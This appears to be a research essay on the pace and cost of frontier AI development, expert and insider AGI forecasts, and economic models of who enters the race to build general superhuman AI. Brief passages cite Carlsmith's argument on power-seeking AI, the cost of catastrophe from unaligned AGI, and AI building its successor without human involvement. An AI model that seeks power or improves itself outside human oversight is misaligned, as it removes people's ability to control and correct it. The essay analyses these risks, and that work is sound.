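Naam also argues that real-world ability is growing much more slowly than the benchmarks imply. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could handle at an 80% success rate grew far less between June and October than METR's trend would predict. The table is less discouraging, because by October agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. At that modest level of success, the length of task they could manage at least doubled in seven months. The table is also consistent with METR's trend, which would have nearly quadrupled it. Perhaps agents' ability to finish long tasks occasionally is improving faster than their reliability.

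The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up research comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks studying internal data at Anthropic. Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's November report at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

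The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up.

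This supersedes Anthropic's earlier finding that there had been no sustained doubling. The company's threshold is the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August it said that its models had not reached this threshold. Based on the November report, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks they now have. METR had already criticised Anthropic's reasoning about an earlier model. In a review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) found that its case on automated research was not adequately supported and relied on weak evidence from a staff survey.

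The November report has serious limits of its own. It covers only one company, and Anthropic could remove anything from the public version. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment. The speed-up may not extend to tasks that are hard to specify, and Anthropic may have underestimated how fast its earlier models improved. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying the details could help others go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

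Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In informal polls and interviews, those who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This could be true of some of their work even if their research goes only twice as fast. If a project takes 100 hours, half of them spent on coding, and AI makes the coding 12 times as fast, the coding takes about 4 hours. The other 50 hours remain, so the project goes only 1.85 times as fast. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, likewise warns against reading an eightfold increase in Anthropic's code as an eightfold increase in research, although some of his colleagues disagree with his analysis.

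Independent tests of whole research projects have been less favourable to AI. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with a newer OpenAI model on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two cases are a small sample, and developers have released stronger models since July. Still, the results fit the other evidence that agents can now do much of the labour of research, while people still have to decide what to try and whether the result is any good.

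### The rising price of leading

Nobody knows what general superhuman AI would cost, because nobody has built it. But we can estimate the cost of trying to stay at the frontier and find out how far known methods go.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). That is far more than one attempt at AGI would cost. Much of the money pays for data centres that serve ordinary customers, who would want cloud computing even if no one were trying to build AGI. Those customers also make an attempt easier to afford, because a company can earn money from the same chips between training runs.

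OpenAI's data-centre project, Stargate, has a planned cost of $500 billion, which gives a better idea of the price for a single developer. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* projects that Stargate's American sites will exceed 9 gigawatts of capacity by 2029, or up to about $55 billion per gigawatt. Only 0.3 gigawatts were in operation in April 2026. For comparison, the largest AI data centre running in September 2026 was Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, at just under one gigawatt in Epoch's ranking.

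Even a developer with enough money can't get all of this at once. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and the developer needs power plants and grid connections as well as buildings. It also has to compete with the richest companies in the world for chips. Nvidia, the main supplier, took in $89 billion from data centres in the three months to July 2026 (Fortune, 2026, *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*).

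For Chinese developers, the limit is partly legal. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia assumed no data-centre sales there in its revenue forecast for the following quarter. A Chinese company with enough money for a frontier attempt may therefore have to use weaker chips, rent computing power abroad or wait for domestic suppliers.

Research is becoming more expensive too. In October 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, up 62% from September. At that rate, one researcher would use $600,000 worth in 250 working days. OpenAI presumably pays less because it runs its own models, but a new entrant using the same tools would pay full price. This gives developers that sell AI a cost advantage in research.

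### The falling price of catching up

While leaders spend more, the cost of any fixed result falls, as in the calculation by Genewein and colleagues. If more efficient methods alone cut costs by a factor of *g* every year, a result that costs *C* today will cost *C*/*g*ⁿ after *n* years. For a result that costs $1 billion now, two illustrative rates give:

| | Costs fall threefold a year | Costs fall sixfold a year |
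|---|---|---|
| Today | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| After one year | $333 million | $167 million |
| After two years | $111 million | $28 million |
| After three years | $37 million | $5 million |

If efficiency improves at the slower rate, a rich university might be able to pay for an attempt after three years, and at the faster rate a small start-up could. The example includes only efficiency gains, so cheaper chips would lower these costs further.

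Recent prices show how fast the cost of *using* AI at a given level can fall. By OpenAI's account, GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost, about two and a half months after the older model's release. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol beat the older Astra on a test of everyday tasks at about a seventh of the cost. OpenAI chose both comparisons. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, found that GPT-6 Astra matched Anthropic's best model on its overall index at about 40% of the cost per task.

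These are the costs of running a finished model. They don't show that the cost of creating such a model fell by as much, because a developer may have spent a great deal on training to make the model cheap to run. Running costs matter to a customer who wants the abilities of earlier models for less, and only indirectly to a company that wants to build its own model.

Some latecomers don't have to build their own model, because some developers release open-weight models, whose published weights anyone with enough hardware can run or modify. In September 2026 the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi released the weights of MiMo-V2.6-Pro and said that it scored 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis index. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR was testing in June, scored 47 on the index in September. This suggests that Xiaomi's model lagged a leading closed model by only three or four months.

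The true lag is probably longer. Xiaomi reported its own figure, and a model can do well on public tests without being as good at unfamiliar work. Leading companies also delay releasing their best models. METR found that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and that they were better than anything it sold. A latecomer that compares itself with the best public model therefore underestimates how far behind it is. If unreleased models also speed up research, the leader's advantage may be growing faster than public scores indicate.

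A company that only wants to sell useful AI may benefit from staying a few months behind the leaders, because it can let others pay for the failed experiments and start from a published model at little cost. Falling prices help much less if an entrant wants to be *first* to general superhuman AI. It has no earlier version to copy, and the leaders can use the same efficiency gains to make a larger attempt. The entrant would still need tens of billions of dollars, a supply of chips, and data centers with enough power to run them.

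## What experts and developers believe about feasibility

An entrant has to commit money before anyone knows whether its attempt will work, so its decision depends on what it believes about feasibility. Few AI researchers think human-level AI is impossible, but researchers disagree widely about when it will arrive and whether known methods can produce it. The heads of leading developers expect it far sooner than most forecasters do.

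### Forecasts of when

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, regularly polls a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry leaders. It also polls superforecasters, generalists who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute surveyed panelists between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It asked how likely it is that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year that will happen if it does.

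To count as AGI, a system on the market would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It could cost at most five times as much to run as the human labour. AGI defined this way is close to general superhuman AI.

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a much larger survey, AI Impacts' fourth of people who publish at leading AI venues. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses in December 2024, got replies from about 10%, and published the results in September 2026.

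In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts mainly asked when there would be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Such machines would be general superhuman AI. AI Impacts told respondents to leave out cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption." It also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation.

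Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has two similar questions with less demanding criteria. "Weakly general AI" is a single system that passes a fixed set of tests. The "first general AI system" has to pass harder tests, including a long Turing test and assembling a model car. The Metaculus dates below are as of 26 July 2026.

| Forecasters | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | A system passes the easier tests | August 2028 |
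| Metaculus users | A system passes the harder tests | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts respondents | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts respondents | Machines can take over every occupation | 2098 |

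The institute's dates make agreement look closer than the experts' answers imply, because they leave out the chance that the panel doesn't agree this century. The median expert put the chance of agreement before 2100 at 80%. Assuming agreement by then, the chance was 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20%, 40% and 60%, so the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the expert who gave the median probability may not be the one who gave the median date.

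Definitions explain why the Metaculus dates come first, but not the rest of the order. AI Impacts uses the most demanding definition, which covers every task, yet it got an earlier date than the institute did. One reason may be that its respondents only had to judge whether machines *could* do the work, while the institute's panelists had to imagine a product on sale and their colleagues agreeing about it. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) criticises another of the panel's questions, about three scenarios for 2030, partly because even the slowest describes something close to AGI, which left anyone who expected less with no scenario to choose.

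The 56-year gap between the two AI Impacts dates is harder to explain. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could also do every job, and the date for jobs should not be later than the date for tasks. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes that the two questions went to different participants in 2023, and the gap in that round was even larger. Portfolio reports that the survey's researchers do not know why the gap is so large. Perhaps people think of a task as short and well defined, and of a job as including all the work that is hard to specify. Whatever the reason, planners shouldn't treat either date as accurate to within a few decades.

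Experts would still disagree even if the questions were worded perfectly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the institute's earlier polls and found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

Survey results also depend on who answers. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about their field. AI Impacts suspects that its survey includes too few people from frontier companies, which now publish less at the venues it draws respondents from. These biases probably push the forecast dates in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

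### Whether known methods are enough

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, ran a survey for its 2025 panel on the future of AI research that asked whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. About three quarters of respondents thought this was unlikely or very unlikely.

Answers to a later poll were more mixed. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, defining AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Only 3.9% thought nobody could build AGI, while 22.3% thought it already existed. Just over half (52.4%) said it would take a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said current methods were enough, and 26.2% said they might be. The sample is small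 and the question differs from the society's, so the two polls are weak evidence that opinion has shifted.

Some respondents to the Cybernews survey doubted that known methods would produce AGI but still expected it soon. About 66% said that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, and 52.4% said that it needed a breakthrough. These figures add up to 118.4%, so at least 18% must have given both answers, presumably because they expect the breakthrough to come quickly.

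LeCun also wants to build AI that exceeds people at important work, but in September 2026 he called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, the French outlet Alliancy reported. A sponsor who shared his view would have reason to fund a different kind of laboratory rather than give up on the goal.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) studied how such technical beliefs relate to views on whether people should build AGI. He surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning, and defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They also chose when AGI should be built: never; eventually, but not soon; soon, but not as fast as possible; or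 as fast as possible.

Only 27% of the sample agreed that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI. Safety researchers were the most convinced, with an average rating of 3.57, compared with 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for people in industry. Yet most safety researchers wanted to build AGI "eventually, but not soon".

People who wanted AGI soon tended to agree that we can always turn off AIs that misbehave (3.4 on average), while those who never wanted it disagreed (1.8). Field describes two clusters of belief, in which AI is either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to want AGI sooner and to know less about safety research.

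The survey can't show whether people want AGI because they think it is controllable, or think it is controllable because they want it. The groups are also small, with at most about ten safety researchers and eighteen people from industry, and most of the safety researchers came through the fellowship that hosted the study. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and those already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

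### Why insiders are more confident

Leaders of AI companies talk about timelines of years rather than decades. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a roughly 60% chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the model might open the era of AGI, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. Within days, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of such claims, disputed that Astra was AGI. In November, Croxton reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) that some experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

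Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of forecasts from the institute's panel fell far short of lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Researchers are similarly split. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Interviewees agreed that AI could come to improve itself repeatedly, but academics were more sceptical than staff at frontier developers that this would lead to explosive growth.

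People in the AI industry also expect larger economic gains from AI than others do. Klement, in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, summarises a survey in which the economist Ezra Karger and colleagues questioned economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public. Even assuming rapid AI progress, only the respondents from the AI industry expected the economy to grow by more than 4% a year. Klement suspects that AI experts' optimism partly reflects their own interests.

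One explanation for the gap is that people who think superhuman AI is close have a strong reason to work for a company building it, while those who think the project is hopeless will probably work elsewhere. Staff would then be more confident than outsiders even if they learned nothing on the job.

The other explanation is that they do learn something, because they use models the public has not seen and watch the work change around them. Some of this information becomes public. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agents' effort for each workday of human labour, though outsiders can't check how much of that effort was useful.

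Early access to models probably can't explain the whole gap. Staff see a new model perhaps a few months before everyone else, while their forecasts can be decades earlier than the panel's. Internal data could still justify a gap that large if they showed that AI was speeding up its own development, as METR concluded about Anthropic in November.

To separate the two explanations, a developer could ask job applicants for their forecasts, then ask them all again a year later, including those who took jobs elsewhere. If new recruits are already as confident as long-serving staff, selection explains most of the gap. If they start out like their peers and then become more confident, something at work changed their minds. That could be colleagues' influence or a stake in the company rather than experience with unreleased models, so it would help to compare staff who have used those models with staff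 who haven't.

Comparing forecasts would also test whether insiders have better information. If they do, their forecasts should be more accurate on questions resolved within a year or two, and outsiders' forecasts should move toward theirs once the models become public. No developer appears to have published the data needed for these comparisons.

### Hype and the forecasting record

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that claims about AGI also help to raise money and influence policy. He calls them "deep hype" because the promised transformation of civilisation has no set date, which makes the claims almost impossible to check today. Ordinary hype is about results expected soon, so people are quickly disappointed if they don't come.

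Vagueness helps the promoters of general superhuman AI attract investment. A technology that might do anything can appeal to investors with quite different hopes, and its promoters can change the promise when one hope fails. Insulin, by contrast, has a specific use, and everyone can see if it fails. Venture capitalists fund risky young companies in the hope of enormous returns, so they need stories about huge future markets. Their money then makes the story more believable, which attracts more money.

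Belsunces Gonçalves thinks that presenting AGI as inevitable and urgent weakens regulation, because it makes democratic oversight look obsolete and private companies look like the right ones to guide it. Even warnings of human extinction can help investors present extreme risk-taking as a moral duty.

His argument is theoretical and draws on statements by AGI's promoters. It does not estimate how much less money developers would have raised with more modest claims. A financial motive doesn't make a claim false, since a company that correctly believed AGI was near would tell its investors so. But a claim that a company would make whether or not it was true is little evidence either way. The company's data deserve more weight, as do claims specific enough to be proved wrong, such as OpenAI's target of March 2028.

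Some insiders deny that the confidence is for show. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote: "This is not a marketing stunt." In the same post, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he added that many executives sound calmer in public than in private. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, however, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her, in an interview described in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Coxon's account is some evidence that his former colleagues are sincere, but they could still be wrong.

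A better answer to the hype critique is that forecasters with nothing to sell have often been too cautious:

- In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts in the field 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so that July, as the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) pointed out.
- In spring 2026 the institute asked how long a task AI would be able to do with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The figure was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4. Before the poll had even closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes.
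- AI Impacts' date for machines that beat people at every task moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024.

The first two are forecasts that events have tested. The third only shows that researchers changed their minds, and their earlier views may have been more accurate. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five kinds of forecasters, found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years but that none of the forecasts was especially reliable.

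The tested forecasts are also about mathematics and software, where a computer can check the answer and progress has been fastest. Cautious forecasts may still prove right about work that needs judgment. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues describe, AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two years, and superforecasters gave 8%. METR's estimate for Anthropic, a twofold speed-up on well-specified tasks, is still below that threefold rate.

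Insiders have sometimes predicted faster progress than occurred. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. More than a year later, in May 2026, Anthropic put the share at its own company at just over 80%, even though it builds the tools and has every reason to use them. By November its share was above 90%.

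## Economic models of who enters

Two investors who both think general superhuman AI has a 10% chance of working can still make opposite decisions if one expects a bigger reward, lower costs or fewer rivals. Economists have modeled how these expectations combine with beliefs about feasibility.

### The break-even rule

Suppose that *n* equally good developers compete for a single prize worth *V*, and that each pays *c* to take part. There is a probability *p* that the thing can be done at all. If it can, one of them wins, and each has the same chance of being the winner. An attempt is then worth its cost when

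*pV*/*n* ≥ *c*

Developers keep entering until one more would expect to lose money. If the prize is worth $1 trillion and each attempt costs $20 billion, five developers enter when there is a 10% chance that one of them will succeed, and 20 enter when that chance is 40%.

But the discovery that raises the chance to 40% may also raise the cost. Researchers might find, for example, that a known method works, but only on an enormous scale that costs $200 billion. Then there is room for just two entrants:

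| Chance that it can be done | Cost of an attempt | Entrants | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 billion | 5 | $100 billion |
| 40% | $20 billion | 20 | $400 billion |
| 40% | $200 billion | 2 | $400 billion |

Better prospects attract entrants and higher costs deter them, so the number of entrants grows only if *p* rises by a larger factor than *c*. From the top row to the bottom row, the number of entrants falls from five to two while total spending quadruples. A fall in the number of entrants is therefore poor evidence that people have become less confident in the project.

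Under the same rule, an actor enters if its estimate of *p* is above a threshold of *nc*/*V*. For a $20 billion attempt, the threshold is 2% with no rivals and 10% with four. Suppose the threshold is 10%, the true chance is 5%, and actors' estimates vary but average 5%. Every actor that enters will have overestimated the odds. This is one more reason to expect developers to be more confident than outsiders.

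An established developer can make it harder for newcomers to enter the market. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), a newcomer must pay a fixed cost to enter, so it enters only if it expects to win the customer and earn more than that cost. The established developer can keep it out by committing in advance to a low price, or by sharing so little of its technology that the newcomer would lose money even at a high price. Only the second approach lets the established developer keep charging a monopoly price. The model is about selling ordinary AI, but many entrants would need those sales to pay for anything more ambitious.

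### Teams that choose how much to spend

Real developers do not all pay the same fixed cost, and a rich one can try to outspend the others. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, treat the race to AGI as an all-pay contest, in which every entrant pays for its research and only the winner gets the prize. If a team invests *x* and its rival invests *y*, the team's chance of winning is

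P(win) = *ax* / (*b* + *x* + *y*)

Here *a* is the highest chance of success the team could reach, given its technology and knowledge. The number *b* measures how hard the research is. When *b* is large, a team has to invest a lot to get close to *a*, even without competitors. Each unit of investment costs *c*, and the prize is worth 1.

Naudé and Dimitri assume that each team wants the highest possible chance of winning, as long as it doesn't expect to lose money. To break even, the team needs *ax*/(*b* + *x* + *y*) to be at least *cx*. Dividing by *x* and rearranging gives

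*x* + *y* ≤ *a*/*c* − *b*

The right-hand side is the team's "competition coefficient", the most the two teams can invest in total before this team expects a loss. The team with the higher coefficient will keep investing after the total has passed its rival's limit. The rival would then lose money on anything it invested, so it stays out. With more than two teams, only those with the highest coefficient can enter, and if no team has a coefficient above zero, nobody enters.

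Suppose a unit of investment costs 1% of the prize, *b* is 10 for both teams, and *a* is 40% for the stronger team and 30% for the weaker one. Their coefficients are then 30 and 20. The stronger team invests 30, has a 30% chance of building AGI, and breaks even. If the weaker team joined in, each unit it invested would cost 1% of the prize and return less than 0.75%.

So an improvement in everyone's prospects makes room for more entrants under the break-even rule, but in the contest the strongest team absorbs the whole improvement by spending more. Frontier AI is probably closer to the contest in this respect, because a developer can improve its chances by buying more compute. But a shortage of chips or power would limit how much compute it could add. In the contest, if the stronger team could invest only 15, the weaker one would enter and invest 5.

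The result also depends on what the teams want. Naudé and Dimitri show that if the stronger team maximises profit instead of its chance of winning, it invests less, which can leave room for the weaker team. In the example, the outcomes are:

| Stronger team wants | Weaker team wants | Stronger invests | Weaker invests | Chance that either builds AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To win | To win | 30 | 0 | 30% |
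| Profit | To win | 7.5 | 12.5 | 22.5% |
| Profit | Profit | 9.6 | 4.7 | 21.6% |

The lone team that wants to win is more likely to build AGI than either pair. The claim that only the most competitive teams take part therefore holds only if the leader is willing to spend until it expects no profit. That may be true of a founder who cares mainly about being first, but it would be strange for a company whose shareholders want a return.

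Naudé and Dimitri conclude that the number of teams is unlikely ever to be very large, which they consider good news for safety. They support this by noting that Amazon, IBM and Google dominate American machine-learning patents. They do not list OpenAI among the dominant companies.

A team that fails to build AGI may still end up with something it can sell. Naudé and Dimitri add this to their model as an intermediate prize, worth a fraction α of the main one, which a team that misses AGI has a chance of up to *d* of winning. The team then invests as if *a* had risen to *a* + α*d*. If α is 0.2 and *d* is 50%, the stronger team in the example increases its investment from 30 to 40, and its chance of building AGI rises from 30% to 32%. (Naudé and Dimitri's formula would give 40%, because it counts the value of the intermediate prize as extra chance of winning the main one.) Revenue from today's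 models similarly pays for attempts that the distant prize alone might not justify.

Naudé and Dimitri nevertheless want governments to offer intermediate prizes by buying advanced AI that meets safety requirements. They also propose taxing the winner at a higher rate the more "unfriendly" its AGI is. In the example, a team that expected to lose 75% of the prize to tax would not enter. But the government would have to measure friendliness and then collect the tax from the owner of what Naudé and Dimitri call a "potentially world-dominating technology".

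### Learning whether it can be done

In both of these models, everyone knows the chance of success from the start, whereas real developers learn about it as they work, partly from failure. *Dynamic Research-and-Development Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997) models firms that are unsure how easy an innovation is. As time passes without success, the firms become more pessimistic, invest less and may leave the race.

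Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its method can work. If it can, each year of research has a 20% chance of success. The probability of five failures in a row is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%, for a method that works, and 100% for one that doesn't. After five failed years, the developer should therefore believe that the method is feasible with probability

(0.5 × 0.33) / (0.5 × 0.33 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 25%

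Its chance of success in the next year has fallen from 10% to 5%. If each year of research costs 6% of the value of the prize, it should have given up after the fourth failure.

Rivals' failures are also evidence against the method. If two developers work independently and both fail for five years, the probability that the method works falls to about 10%. This makes it hard to predict how the number of competitors affects investment. Malueg and Tsutsui find that more competitors tend to make each firm invest more if beliefs are held fixed, but beliefs also change at a different rate when more firms are trying.

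A rival's *partial* success can reverse the decline. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, points out that such news makes a firm less likely to win, because the rival is now ahead, but also suggests that the project may be easier than the firm thought.

After the five failed years, a rival might reach a milestone that is six times as likely if the method works as if it doesn't. The developer's belief that the method works should then rise from 25% to 66%. If the rival's lead also cuts the developer's chance of finishing first with a working method from 50% to 20%, the developer's overall chance of winning still rises slightly, from 12% to 13%, so the rival's success should encourage the developer. If a bigger lead cut the chance of finishing first to 10%, the overall chance would drop to 7%.

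*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which studies when firms stop because further progress is dangerous, cites earlier race models in which falling behind discourages a firm. Choi's model helps explain why a breakthrough at one AI company might instead attract new competitors. He suggests that it may also explain why firms sometimes shelve an innovation, presumably because rivals would learn from its use that the project was worth pursuing. But AI developers can't always keep their results secret, because a company that needs another $10 billion has to show them to potential funders.

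When firms keep their results secret, they can learn only from what their rivals do. *Competitive experimentation with private information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2010) models two firms that each have private evidence about feasibility and see only whether the other is still in the race. A firm with strong evidence enters whatever its rival does, and a firm with very weak evidence stays out. A firm in between goes ahead only if its rival does, because the rival's entry suggests that it has promising evidence.

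The same reasoning can keep firms in a race for too long. A firm with disappointing results may carry on because its rival hasn't quit, while the rival carries on for the same reason. When one quits, the other realises that its rival's results were poor too, and may quit at once and wish it had done so earlier. Moscarini and Squintani call this the "survivor's curse".

If all the evidence were public, firms with different costs would almost always leave at different times, the less efficient one first. With private evidence, they may leave almost together. Moscarini and Squintani therefore suggest that simultaneous exits by dissimilar firms are a sign of private information. They mention the "fifth-generation" computer projects that Japan, the United States, Britain and a European programme pursued in the 1980s and abandoned around 1990. But the machines' poor sales were public, so private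 information may not be why the projects ended at about the same time.

AI developers are more open than the firms in this economic model, since they sell their AI systems and outsiders test them. But they still have private evidence, such as the three unreleased models that METR found at Anthropic. If each company treats the others' spending as a sign that they know something encouraging, several could continue after their own results turn bad, and if one then withdrew, others could quickly follow.

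### When one optimist is enough

An entrant that overestimates feasibility mostly wastes its own money. Misjudging whether success would be good is worse, because everyone may have to live with the result. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a general problem of this kind, the unilateralist's curse. If any one of several well-meaning actors can do something alone, the most optimistic of them effectively decides whether it happens.

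Suppose an act would do harm, with a value of −1, and each actor's estimate of its value has a standard error of 1. An actor goes ahead if its own estimate is above zero, which happens with probability 16%. With five independent actors, the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58%. With ten it is 82%. The risk rises with the number of actors even though each is as cautious and accurate as before. To keep the overall risk at 16%, each of the five would have to go ahead only if its estimate was above about 0.8.

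These figures hold only if the actors' mistakes are independent. Laboratories that read the same papers and hire each other's staff will share many errors. If every laboratory made the same error, the probability would stay at 16% however many laboratories there were.

The calculation also assumes that each developer can act alone, but most need a sponsor. If each of the five developers had its own sponsor, and each sponsor made an independent and equally accurate judgment, the chance that at least one developer and its sponsor would both decide to go ahead would be only 12%. This is a strong reason for sponsors to do their own assessments, because a sponsor that relies on what the developer tells it will repeat the developer's mistakes and provide much less protection.

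Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, expects the number of actors who can build such systems to grow after the first success unless people actively try to prevent it. He is writing about AI that makes plans, understands how power works and outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer power, which need not be general superhuman AI. He argues that the more actors can build it, the more likely it is that some of them will be overconfident about safety, care less about harm to others or have more to gain from taking a risk. In a note, he compares this to the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder in an auction tends to have overestimated the item's value.

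Carlsmith adds that similar reasoning applies to many industries, and that how much trouble results is an empirical question. Drug companies also compete to be first, but regulation and legal liability may help prevent a race to the bottom on safety. The falling cost of repeating earlier results does suggest that more actors will become capable, at least among those following the leaders.

### When states enter

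A state may want general superhuman AI for reasons other than profit, and may fear a rival that has it. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) ask when a government would start a crash programme to build AGI, like the Manhattan Project.

Levin and Maas argue that a large budget speeds up research only on some problems. When a problem needs a series of new ideas, each building on the one before, hiring thousands of people does little to help. Once researchers can divide the problem into well-defined parts, many teams can work on it at once. Levin and Maas call the period when a huge budget could finish the job within several years a "runway". They argue that the United States could have spent 40% of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend the money on.

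As long as governments believe that no amount of money would get them to AGI soon, they lose little by cooperating. That could change suddenly. A government that decides it could reach AGI soon by spending enough will also realise that its rival could, and may start at once even if it isn't sure that this would work.

A small example shows how much depends on what each side expects. Suppose a sprint costs $200 billion, winning is worth $1 trillion, and losing to the rival costs $3 trillion. If both states enter and AGI is feasible, each has an even chance of winning. Their choices depend on the probability that AGI is feasible:

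- **Below 10%,** neither enters.
- **Between 10% and 20%,** each enters if it expects the other to, and stays out if it is confident that the other will.
- **Above 20%,** both enter whatever they expect, although both would be better off if neither did.

At 15%, for example, a state that entered alone would pay $200 billion for an expected gain of $150 billion. If only its rival entered, the state would have an expected loss of $450 billion. Entering as well would reduce that to $350 billion.

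Levin and Maas describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by entering whatever the other does. In this example, that is true only above 20%. Between 10% and 20%, neither state would want to break an agreement to stay out if it could check that the other was keeping it. Inspections would therefore be most useful before AGI looks clearly feasible, when governments are probably least interested in paying for them.

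Danger could also keep a state out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the expected payoff to whoever deploys AGI first as

(1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

where π is the probability that the AGI is aligned (that it does what its makers intend), *S* is the follower's share of the market, *D* is the cost of a global catastrophe and *I* is the investment. If *D* is large enough, winning is worse than having no race. But a state that is sure its rival will deploy AGI anyway faces the catastrophe whether or not it enters, so the danger gives it much less reason to stay out.

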